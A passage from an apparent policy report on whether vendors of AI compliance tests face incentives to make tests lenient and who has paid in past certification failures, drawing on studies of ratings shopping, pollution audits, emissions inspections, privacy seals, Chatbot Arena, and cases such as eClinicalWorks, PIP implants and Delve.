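Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about a product's quality. Sellers of excellent products want buyers to know how good those products are, and a rival certifier can win their business by disclosing it. This works less well for legal compliance because, although an employer might pay more for a better screener, one that barely meets the requirements is as lawful as one that far exceeds them.

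### Shopping for a favourable result

Competition can make matters worse if companies can hide results they dislike. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model the market for credit ratings, which estimate how risky an investment is. In their model, the company selling the investment can obtain several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. The published ratings are then too generous even if every agency makes an unbiased estimate, and adding more agencies increases the bias. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, describing banks that paid an agency only if it gave the rating they wanted and otherwise tried a competitor.

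The same thing could happen with test suites. Suppose the staffing firm's screener should fail, and each vendor's suite has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the firm tries five suites whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the screener is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The firm files the passing report, and an authority reading it has no reason to suspect the vendor, whose test was as accurate as the others. In practice the suites would probably share some blind spots, so the chance would be lower than 67%.

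Skreta and Veldkamp find that the incentive to shop for ratings grows with an investment's complexity. Rating agencies give similar ratings to simple investments, so a second opinion is hardly worth buying, but they disagree about complex ones. Similarly, an F1 score should be the same whichever vendor calculates it, but a "fairness" score might differ because vendors define fairness differently and use different cases and judge models.

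Article 9 of the AI Act should discourage this kind of shopping, because a provider has to define its metrics and thresholds before it tests. But a firm could try several vendors' products informally, then write down a metric and present it as defined before testing. To detect this, an authority would need records from the vendors the firm rejected.

### Evidence from pollution audits

Field studies of other industries suggest that testers respond to these incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year, and the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when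 the work at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 factories. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

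- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

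Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors also reported 73% of particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the independent readings were in that range. The reforms cut false passes by about 80%. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

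Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, and that the reforms didn't just attract more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

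The Gujarat auditors had to invent readings, which is fraud. But a software vendor could get a similar result by leaving difficult cases out of its test, and every score it reported would still be genuine.

### Evidence from car inspections

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied how testers compete for customers in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State. Most of the facilities were businesses such as repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers. The state sets the price of a test, so facilities can't compete by offering discounts, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. Losing a customer could mean losing far more than the test fee of about $11 or $27, because servicing and repairing one popular model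 cost over $2,200 a year.

Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's age, mileage, make and model raised the estimate slightly.

The study is observational, so something other than leniency might explain the pattern, but three details make this less likely. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not pass more cars when they had competitors nearby. New businesses, which needed to win customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones. The effect was concentrated in cars from model year 2000 or earlier, which had a looser testing rule that made cheating easier, and it almost disappeared for newer cars.

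The last result is probably the most relevant to AI, because it suggests that competition does more damage when the tester has more discretion. A vendor that chooses the test cases, the judge model and the pass mark has a great deal of discretion. A higher legal standard may not help much if the tester keeps it. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

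### Evidence from privacy seals

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. It is a closer parallel to compliance software than a garage is, because it charged businesses for a document they could show to other people. A seal cost a site up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software automatically gave each site a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed programs on virtual computers to look for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity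 or compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

BBBOnLine's competing seal had stricter requirements, and only 3 of the 287 sites that carried it were untrustworthy. With so few failures, its advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance. The seal was also less successful commercially. Approval was slow, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

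TRUSTe rejected Edelman's conclusion in September 2006, while an early version of the study was circulating. It replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This shows that the process had some effect, although a 12% rejection rate could reflect either a lenient standard or a good set of applicants. The study also calls for caution because Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor looked for problems that TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit, such as large amounts of email. Its figures show that worse sites were more likely to have the seal, but they don't show that TRUSTe lowered its standards to attract them.

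The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), and the FTC approved the final order in March 2015. TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each check it allegedly missed. The legal blog Inside Privacy pointed out that the order did not mention any consequences for the companies that held TRUSTe's seals.

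The FTC acted against TRUSTe for allegedly breaking its promises, not for setting criteria that were too easy. A vendor that promises very little about its test would be harder to pursue on the same grounds.

### Picking the best score on an AI leaderboard

The best-documented example from AI testing is selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes determine each model's score and rank.

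*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a small group of companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose, and that one company had tested 27 private versions. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons. The researchers also entered their own models and found that submitting several versions could raise the best score even when the models were identical.

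This works even without fake votes. Every score depends partly on luck, so the highest of ten scores probably reflects good luck as well as a good model.

LMArena, the company behind the site, disputed parts of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the 100-point figure came from numbers unrelated to Chatbot Arena and that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% given in the paper. According to The Decoder, LMArena also denied that submitting many versions automatically gives a company an advantage. It added that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases.

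The software developer Simon Willison found that last argument disappointing, because a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scores highest. He is right that the incentive remains, but how much it distorts the ranking depends on whether the site bases the published score on new votes. If it does, the part of the score due to luck should shrink as people keep voting. The 100-point estimate is therefore less certain than the finding that companies could choose among private results.

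Chatbot Arena measures popularity, and its scores have no legal effect. But the staffing firm could do something similar with its 200 preset cases. Suppose it tries ten slightly different sets of instructions for its screener, and each version has a true failure rate of 1%. Any one version has a 13% chance of passing all 200 cases. If the results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will. A vendor could reveal the repeated attempts by listing every run in the final report, but it would have less reason to do so if its customers mainly wanted to pass.

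### When a platform sells both the model and the test

A cloud platform may earn very little from the tests it sells. Running one of Microsoft's evaluators on the staffing firm's 200 cases would cost about $12 at the prices mentioned earlier. If the firm expects to spend €5,000 a month on models and hosting once the screener is on sale, a failed test that delays the launch by three months would cost the platform €15,000 in revenue. The New York repair shops were in much the same position, because they offered a cheap test alongside a far more valuable service.

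However, a failed test can also increase a platform's sales, because the customer might switch to a more expensive model, pay for extra safety filters and run the tests again. Moving to another cloud company is a lot of work, so a platform may not need to be lenient to keep its customers. A large company also has other business to lose if one of its tests causes a scandal. It is therefore hard to predict from incentives alone whether a platform's tests will be easier than a specialist's.

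A more likely problem is that the test will suit the platform's own models. The platform's engineers presumably run the test during development and fix the failures they find, so their models may do better on it than on an unfamiliar test of the same difficulty. Using a model from the same family to grade the answers could add to the advantage, given the evidence that judge models often favour text like their own. Customers comparing models would then see a misleading difference, even if nobody intended it.

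Outsiders can check for this only if they can see the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide some or all of their testing process. Its examples include Scale AI, which has run leaderboards for AI models and also sold training data to AI developers. Keeping the questions secret makes them harder for models to memorise, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favour the evaluator's own products or customers.

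### Why a vendor might prefer a strict test

A vendor can't make its test too easy, because its reports are useful only while regulators and customers believe them. In the earlier calculation, adding €2 million in lost sales reduced the break-even chance from 40% to 13%. But a lax vendor can keep its reputation for a long time. By Edelman's measure, the share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006, when TRUSTe had about as many members as it had ever had. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so well-behaved early members make the seal look good for later members. People may learn even more slowly about a CV screener, because rejected applicants rarely find out how it scored anyone else.

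Some customers want a strict test. A developer who uses a suite to find bugs wants it to catch them before customers do. An employer buying a screener might ask which suite the staffing firm used and refuse a weak one. These buyers are rather like the New York organisations that tested their own vehicles and were not trying to please an outside customer. But a vendor can serve both demanding and careless customers by letting each choose the pass mark. Their reports could then carry the same logo, and only a close reader would see the difference.

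Other vendors make money when a test finds faults. A company that sells protection against malicious prompts has a strong incentive to show that a customer's system is vulnerable to them. Repair shops in New York had a similar incentive, since they might earn money by repairing a car that failed. Bennett and colleagues argue that this incentive was weaker than the incentive to keep the customer, partly because drivers could take a failed car to another facility.

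Vendors have an incentive to test strictly for the faults they sell fixes for. A security company might offer a very demanding test for malicious prompts, and perhaps exaggerate the danger, while barely testing whether a screening tool ranks women fairly. A customer who sees a long list of security failures could wrongly conclude that the whole test suite is strict.

### Is there direct evidence about AI compliance vendors?

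None of this evidence shows an AI compliance vendor deliberately making a test easy. The auditors whom Duflo and colleagues caught misreporting were auditing factories. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about AI, but it describes a public ranking that companies could exploit, not a compliance product. The accusations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, mainly concern security and privacy audits. The health-records company eClinicalWorks faced allegations about preparing its own product for a known test.

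It is also early to expect much evidence, because the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 and so few companies have yet had to defend a test report to an authority. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. They argue that this gives companies a reason to look for ways around the rules, but they found little documentation of anyone doing so. Their paper is about the companies the Act regulates, which are the vendors' customers.

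In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. They also report that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. This evidence concerns audits of a few large companies, where the parties negotiate each contract individually. A vendor with thousands of customers may behave differently.

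A vendor may sell a weak test without having a bad motive. Good tests are expensive to build, and a vendor may not know what its customers' systems do. Credo AI used an evaluator for hateful content as a fairness control, perhaps to please customers, but just as plausibly because Microsoft had no better evaluator.

Stronger evidence of intent would have to come from inside a vendor, such as messages about customers who kept failing, or a version history showing that the vendor removed difficult cases after complaints. Researchers could learn something from outside by adapting the Gujarat method to build a CV screener with known faults, run it through several vendors' suites and record which faults each suite missed. If the vendors that depended most on renewals also had the easiest tests, that would be a good reason to ask for the internal records.

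## Who paid in past cases when a passed test proved inadequate?

Software vendors, an inspection company and a credit-rating agency have had to pay after a product with a passing result turned out to be defective. In each case, the claimants accused them of making false statements or of missing something they should have checked. The five cases below all come from outside AI testing, and nobody in them paid merely because an honest, carefully made test was too weak.

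| Case | Who vouched for the product | What allegedly went wrong | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks (US) | An independent certifier | The vendor prepared its software for the known test questions | The vendor, its founders and three employees |
| accessiBe (US) | accessiBe itself | The vendor claimed that its tool made any website compliant | accessiBe, and some customers in separate lawsuits |
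| PIP implants (France and Germany) | TÜV Rheinland, a notified body | The manufacturer used unapproved silicone and inspectors missed it | TÜV Rheinland, in France |
| Rembrandt notes (Australia) | Standard & Poor's | The agency relied on a wrong figure from the bank behind the product | The agency, the bank and the seller |
| Delve (US) | Accounting firms that used Delve's platform | Delve wrote evidence and audit conclusions in advance, which it denies | No court had ordered anyone to pay by April 2026 |

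### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

eClinicalWorks sells electronic health records software to medical practices. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), a law firm's note, traces the case back to a 2009 law that used financial rewards and penalties to move doctors and hospitals away from paper records. To collect the rewards, they had to use certified software. A developer got its product certified by declaring that it met the government's criteria and then passing tests run by an independent certifier.

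One of these tests covered standard drug codes, which let different computer systems recognise the same medicine. The software was supposed to look up any code in a complete database. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks gave its software only the 16 codes it needed for the test. If the full database had held 10,000 codes, a certifier who asked for one at random would have had a 99.84% chance of exposing the trick. If the staffing firm knew the platform's 200 preset cases, it could cheat in the same way by programming its CV screener to recognise those CVs and give the expected answers.

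The government also alleged more dangerous faults. In certain situations, the software did not reliably check for drug interactions or record orders for scans. It did not keep an accurate log of what users did, and it made it hard for doctors to move patients' data to a competitor's product.

Doctors relied on the certificate when they bought the software and when they claimed the government's money, so their claims were false, although they may not have known anything was wrong. The False Claims Act allows the US government to recover money from a company that causes others to submit false claims, so the Justice Department could pursue eClinicalWorks instead of its customers. In 2017, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that made the payments, told doctors that it did not plan to audit them to find out whether they had relied on the flawed software.

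The certifier also escaped liability. The US Department of Justice alleged that eClinicalWorks had hidden the defects from the certifier, and the settlement didn't require the certifier to pay anything. That may have been fair, since the certifier had followed the official procedure. But the test was predictable, which made the deception much easier, and nobody had to pay for that weakness.

eClinicalWorks and three of its founders accepted joint responsibility for $154.92 million, which means the government could demand the whole sum from any of them. A developer paid another $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The total also settled allegations that the company had paid customers to promote its product, so it isn't a clean measure of what the failed certification cost. About $30 million went to Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City and who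 started the lawsuit as a whistleblower.

The settlement required eClinicalWorks to offer doctors free updates and let them move their data to another vendor without charge. The company also had to warn customers about safety problems and pay for an outside organisation to examine its quality control for five years. The settlement did not include compensation for patients, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

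Ropes & Gray took the settlement as a sign that the Justice Department would examine health records software in general more closely. Two years later Greenway Health, a competitor, agreed to pay $57.25 million over similar allegations that it had deceived its certifier.

### accessiBe's promise of compliance

accessiBe, an Israeli company, sells a tool called accessWidget that a business can add to its website with a short piece of code. The tool scans the site and changes how pages work for disabled visitors, for example by adding descriptions of images for blind people who use software that reads pages aloud. The relevant standard was the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of testable requirements that American courts and businesses often use as a benchmark, although US law does not formally impose it on most private websites.

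accessiBe supplied the tool, told customers that it would make their sites compliant, and gave them an accessibility statement to display. No independent tester took part. The company advertised that AI would do most of the work within 48 hours and that the tool would keep rescanning the site for new content.

The FTC alleged in January 2025 that these claims were false because some sites with the tool installed still had menus, headings, tables and images that did not meet the guidelines. Software can easily check whether an image has a description, but it is harder to check whether the description would help someone who can't see the image. The FTC also accused accessiBe of presenting paid articles and reviews as independent opinions, so businesses that researched the product before buying it may have been reading the company's own marketing.

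accessiBe settled for $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final that April. The company may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence. At the basic price of $490 a year, $1 million would refund about 2,000 annual subscriptions. accessiBe advertised more than 100,000 websites as users, so the payment came to less than $10 per site.

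Some customers had already paid much more to deal with lawsuits against them. Anthony Murphy, who is blind, sued the eyewear retailer Eyebobs in 2021 over a site that used accessiBe's tool. Eyebobs settled and agreed to hire an accessibility consultant and fix the site. Under the federal disability law used in such cases, a private claimant can get a court order and legal fees but not damages. A business that loses may therefore have to pay both sides' lawyers, as well as pay for the manual work that the tool was supposed to replace.

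UsableNet, which sells competing accessibility services, counted more than 1,000 lawsuits in 2024 against businesses that had a vendor's accessibility tool on their sites. Installing such a tool is therefore a poor defence, though the count doesn't show that the tools attract lawsuits, because many businesses without one also get sued. That same year Tribeca Skin Center, a dermatology practice in New York, tried to pass the cost back to its vendor, accessiBe. It brought a proposed class action alleging that it was sued despite using the tool and that accessiBe did not provide the support it had promised.

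### PIP implants and TÜV Rheinland

As many as 400,000 women around the world received breast implants sold by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. EU law required a notified body to take part in the conformity assessment, as the AI Act's stricter procedures do. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and inspection company, which examined the implants' design documents and PIP's quality system.

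The documents described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled most of the implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. A British government review later found that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others. TÜV Rheinland gave advance notice of all eight of its factory visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors did not order tests on the implants. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

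Patients and surgeons had relied on the CE marking, but PIP was insolvent when they sought compensation. Its insurance paid at most €3 million and covered only women who had surgery in France, and in 2020 the EU Court of Justice refused to extend it to a German patient. A French criminal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison, but that did not produce enough money for the victims. TÜV Rheinland was the obvious remaining defendant, although it argued that it was also a victim of the fraud.

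Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the inspectors had to do. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

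The Court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages. Courts in Germany and France came to different conclusions.

#### Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. On the facts before the court, TÜV Rheinland had no reason to suspect PIP, so the law required only the ordinary checks, which were clearly poor at detecting a manufacturer that hid its materials.

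In 2020, in a case brought by a public health insurer, the same court took a broader view of the law and held that a notified body can be liable directly to patients if it culpably breaches its duties, even though its contract is with the manufacturer. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether TÜV Rheinland had done so. To get compensation, German patients still had to prove that the inspectors had missed a warning sign.

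#### France

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland negligent in November 2013 and ordered it to pay interim compensation of €3,000 each to more than 1,600 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, so the women faced having to return the money. In January 2017 the Toulon court ruled against the company in another case and ordered it to pay 20,000 women €60 million in interim compensation.

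In October 2018 France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the 2015 reversal and sent that case to the Paris Court of Appeal. One important issue was that PIP had bought far too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it was making. In May 2021 the Paris court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but only for implants from September 2006 onwards. Litigation continued, including over how much individual women should receive.

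The German and French courts judged the same inspectors at the same factory under the same EU directive. They disagreed mainly about whether the inspectors had seen, or should have seen, enough to become suspicious. Schmitt could not prove this in Germany, but the claimants in France could point to a simple comparison between the silicone PIP bought and the implants it sold.

If the German approach applied to an AI test, a tester that followed the required procedure and had no reason to doubt its customer might avoid liability. It would be more likely to be liable if its own files contained warning signs. For example, an assessor might receive test logs listing 10,000 photographs as processed by a biometric system, along with a cloud bill for processing only 500. That discrepancy would be reason enough to question the results, even without a better benchmark.

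### Bathurst and the bank's volatility figure

In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created the Rembrandt notes, an investment whose returns depended on the price of insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. The notes were designed to recover losses by taking larger positions. This worked if prices recovered, but a long run of losses could wipe out almost the entire investment.

ABN AMRO paid the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) to assess the notes. S&P used a computer model to simulate how the notes would perform in many possible futures and gave them its highest rating, AAA. The model needed a figure for volatility, how much prices normally move up and down. ABN AMRO suggested 15%, and S&P used that figure without calculating its own, although it had access to the data. The true historical figure was about 28%.

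A simplified example shows how much the volatility assumption can matter. Suppose an investment fails if prices move 60% in the wrong direction, and price movements follow a normal distribution. With volatility of 15%, that is a move of four standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. With volatility of 28%, it is 2.1 standard deviations, and the probability rises to about 1 in 60. S&P's real model was more complicated, but it was also sensitive to this assumption.

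Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a company that dealt in investments for local councils, sold about A$16 million of the notes to councils in New South Wales. The councils relied on the rating because they could not model the notes themselves. They lost more than 90% of the money they invested during the financial crisis.

In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services (No 5)* (2012), the Federal Court of Australia held S&P, ABN AMRO and LGFS liable to the councils and divided responsibility equally among them. Justice Jayne Jagot found that the AAA rating was misleading and that no reasonably competent agency would have given it. She rejected S&P's argument that its ratings were only opinions and that its disclaimers told investors to make their own enquiries, because S&P knew investors like the councils would rely on the rating. An appeal court upheld the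 main findings in 2014.

S&P was still liable despite ABN AMRO's wrong figure, because it was supposed to check what the bank told it. LGFS also owed a third of the damages, although it had no part in writing the model, because it had recommended the notes to councils that trusted its advice.

Governance software can have the same weakness. With Credo AI's integration, for example, the customer supplies the file of outputs that the evaluator scores. A vendor that reports only "your file scored 0.92" has said little about where the file came from, but one that reports that the system is fair is also vouching for the customer's choice of data. *Bathurst* suggests that an Australian court might ask such a vendor why it never looked at the data. The comparison with S&P is closest if the vendor knows that employers will read the report before buying the screener, since S&P knew that investors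 would read its rating.

### Delve and the leaked audit reports

Delve is an American start-up whose software prepares companies for security audits. Its customers often want a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's safeguards for data. A "Type II" report also covers whether the safeguards worked over a period, commonly several months. Businesses frequently ask for such a report before buying software from another company.

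In a normal audit, the company describes its safeguards and provides evidence, and the accounting firm designs the tests and writes the conclusions. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes the original process as slow and expensive because auditors had to go through the safeguards in detail with a company's staff. Delve's selling point was that it could make customers compliant in days.

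#### The allegations

In March 2026, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) accused the company Delve of faking compliance. The post's anonymous author worked for one of Delve's customers and wrote it with people from other customers. According to the post, Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped the price to $6,000 when the author's company mentioned a competitor. The lower price also included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a system. Even if all $6,000 had gone to those experts, they would have earned just $30 an hour. The author says their company received only an automated scan.

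deepdelver also describes a platform full of ready-made evidence, including minutes for board meetings that never took place, accounts of security exercises and a list of ten standard risks. Customers could accept each document with a click. A public web page listing the company's security measures was available before anyone had done any work, and it included measures the company never took.

The most specific evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' reports. The group behind the post analysed 575 files, 494 of them SOC 2 reports and the rest forms for another standard. One awkwardly worded sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports. The claim that the reports were nearly identical comes from this overlap, but one shared sentence does not prove that everything else was the same. Companies using the same platform might well describe similar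 safeguards in the same words.

The 259 Type II reports are more troubling because the repeated text included the auditors' conclusions. According to deepdelver, all of them stated that the auditor could not test certain safeguards because the customer had not experienced a security incident, made a significant change in key staff or lost one of its own clients. All 259 had the same grammatical mistake in the conclusion about security incidents. They also gave a conclusion about incidents where they should have stated whether the company had insurance.

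It is very unlikely that all of those statements were true. If each company independently had a 90% chance of having no significant staff change during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% per company, the chance would be only 7%. The text almost certainly came from a template.

Many of the files were drafts, so whether this amounts to fraud depends on what the auditors did with them. An auditor who received a draft, tested the safeguards and corrected the conclusions could still have produced an honest report. deepdelver alleges that accounting firms signed the template text without doing this, and that some drafts contained an auditor's verdict before the customer had described its systems. An investigator would need the final signed reports and the auditors' working papers to settle the question.

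#### Delve's response

Delve denies faking anything. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that overlapping language is normal because companies adopt standard sets of safeguards. It describes the board minutes and policies as starting points for customers to edit.

Overlapping test results are harder to explain than overlapping descriptions of safeguards, which have an innocent explanation. Delve also says that the customer receives a draft report to edit before independent testing takes place. Both sides therefore agree that a draft can exist before the auditor tests anything, but they disagree about whether it contains the auditor's findings and whether the auditor does real work afterwards.

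Delve's chief executive later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and acknowledged that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced free repeat audits and the removal of some accounting firms from Delve's network. The company also stopped any automation that interacts with auditors' work. These changes address several of the complaints but don't confirm the accusations, because a company losing its customers' trust might make the same changes even if the accusations were false.

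Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack, alleging that someone had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen internal data, including its audit-tracking spreadsheet. This allegation tends to support the spreadsheet's authenticity, since the company describes the document as its own. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Kaushik and his co-founder, Selin Kocalar, repeated the accusation in a video on 3 April. By then Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its programme.

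#### Who relied on the reports, and who might pay

Delve's customers relied on the reports to win business, and their own clients relied on them to judge whether data would be safe. Some customers were also at fault. In the post, one customer admits that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The company also kept quiet after Delve's software gave false answers to a client's security questions. Such a company might have a complaint against Delve and face one from its own client over the same report.

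*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the legal risk. The accounting firms may also face legal risk. A month before the Delve allegations, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned accountants about platforms that promise favourable results or unrealistic deadlines, and noted that accountants can be liable for false claims others make on their behalf.

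The first major lawsuit involves a longer chain of companies. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance news site, describes the events behind it:

1. BerriAI, which makes a popular software tool called LiteLLM, obtained its security certifications through Delve and displayed them publicly.
2. In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and released two infected versions, which were available for about 40 minutes.
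3. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the attack had affected it. Criminals claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data.
4. Heidi White and Kristen Beltran brought a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas. In an amended complaint of 5 April, they named Mercor, BerriAI and Delve as defendants.

White and Beltran allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports, which is every SOC 2 file in the leak. The text analysis can't support the full allegation, because the files included drafts. White and Beltran also point out that BerriAI dropped Delve after the attack and announced that it would get new certifications through another vendor. But BerriAI had a good commercial reason to distance itself from Delve, whatever it believed about the old certificates.

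White and Beltran may find it hardest to connect Delve's work to the stolen data, because Mercor was not a Delve customer. They would probably need to show that a genuine audit would have led BerriAI to protect its publishing credentials better, or that Mercor would not have used LiteLLM without the certificates. The first argument is plausible because SOC 2 audits examine how companies control access to their systems, though a company that passes a careful audit can still have its credentials stolen.

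A successful claim might pay each person little. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of data-breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 that found typical payments of $1 to $5 per class member. At that rate, the 40,000 people in one of the related class actions against Mercor would receive a total of $40,000 to $200,000, although the sensitivity of the data could lead to a larger settlement. When the site described the lawsuits in April 2026, no court had found any defendant liable.

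### Did liability follow deceit, carelessness or inadequacy?

Of these claims, Schmitt's is the closest to a case about a test that was merely inadequate, and she lost. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so they could not catch a manufacturer that hid its silicone, but German judges found that the inspectors had done what the law required with the information they had. A job applicant would have similar difficulty winning a claim if a vendor had sold the staffing firm 200 weak test cases and described them accurately.

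Deceit made it much easier to get money from a vendor, at least when a public authority brought the case. eClinicalWorks and accessiBe both settled, so no judge decided whether they intended to mislead anyone. The FTC did not need to prove intent, because American consumer law prohibits claims that are likely to mislead customers even if the company believes them. A vendor that sincerely but wrongly advertises "AI Act compliance in one click" could face a similar case.

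The size of the payments had little to do with how bad the tests were. eClinicalWorks paid 155 times as much as accessiBe, in large part because the US government had relied on the certificates when spending public money and had a powerful law for recovering it. No government subsidizes employers for installing lawful CV screeners, so a vendor of AI tests is unlikely to face a similar claim unless it sells to public bodies or helps companies win public contracts.

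Carelessness was enough to make the tester liable in Australia, and in France from 2006. In both countries the claimants could point to a specific check the tester should have made. S&P could have calculated volatility from data it already had, and TÜV Rheinland's inspectors could have compared silicone purchases with implant sales. A claimant suing an AI test vendor would want equally concrete evidence, such as an internal study in which the judge model missed half of all discriminatory explanations. Arguing that the vendor should have written a better test would be much less persuasive, because the vendor could reply that experts disagree about what a better test would be.

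The claimants' circumstances also mattered. The Australian councils knew how much money they had lost and had documents showing why they bought the notes. The women with PIP implants were harmed far more seriously, but many spent years in court and at first received only €3,000 each. Rejected job applicants would be in a weaker position than either group, since they may never learn that a CV screener misjudged them, let alone which company tested it.

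Five disputes cannot show how often inadequate tests lead to compensation. They became known because somebody discovered the problem and pursued it, which probably doesn't happen with most weak tests. They also come from different legal systems, and three involve settlements or unproven allegations. But the PIP litigation gives test vendors a reason to care about their customers' finances. Once PIP had no money left, its victims turned to the company that had approved its paperwork. A small staffing firm could also go bankrupt before the people its screener rejected get to court.

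## Can injured people or customers recover from the test vendor?

A customer has the most direct claim against a test vendor, but the contract often limits that claim to a small sum. Someone physically injured by the tested system has a reasonable argument in some countries, while a job applicant unfairly rejected by a CV screener has almost none. Courts do not appear to have ruled on an AI compliance test yet, so claimants would have to argue from a new EU law on defective products, older cases about auditors and inspectors, and the contracts.

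### Defective products

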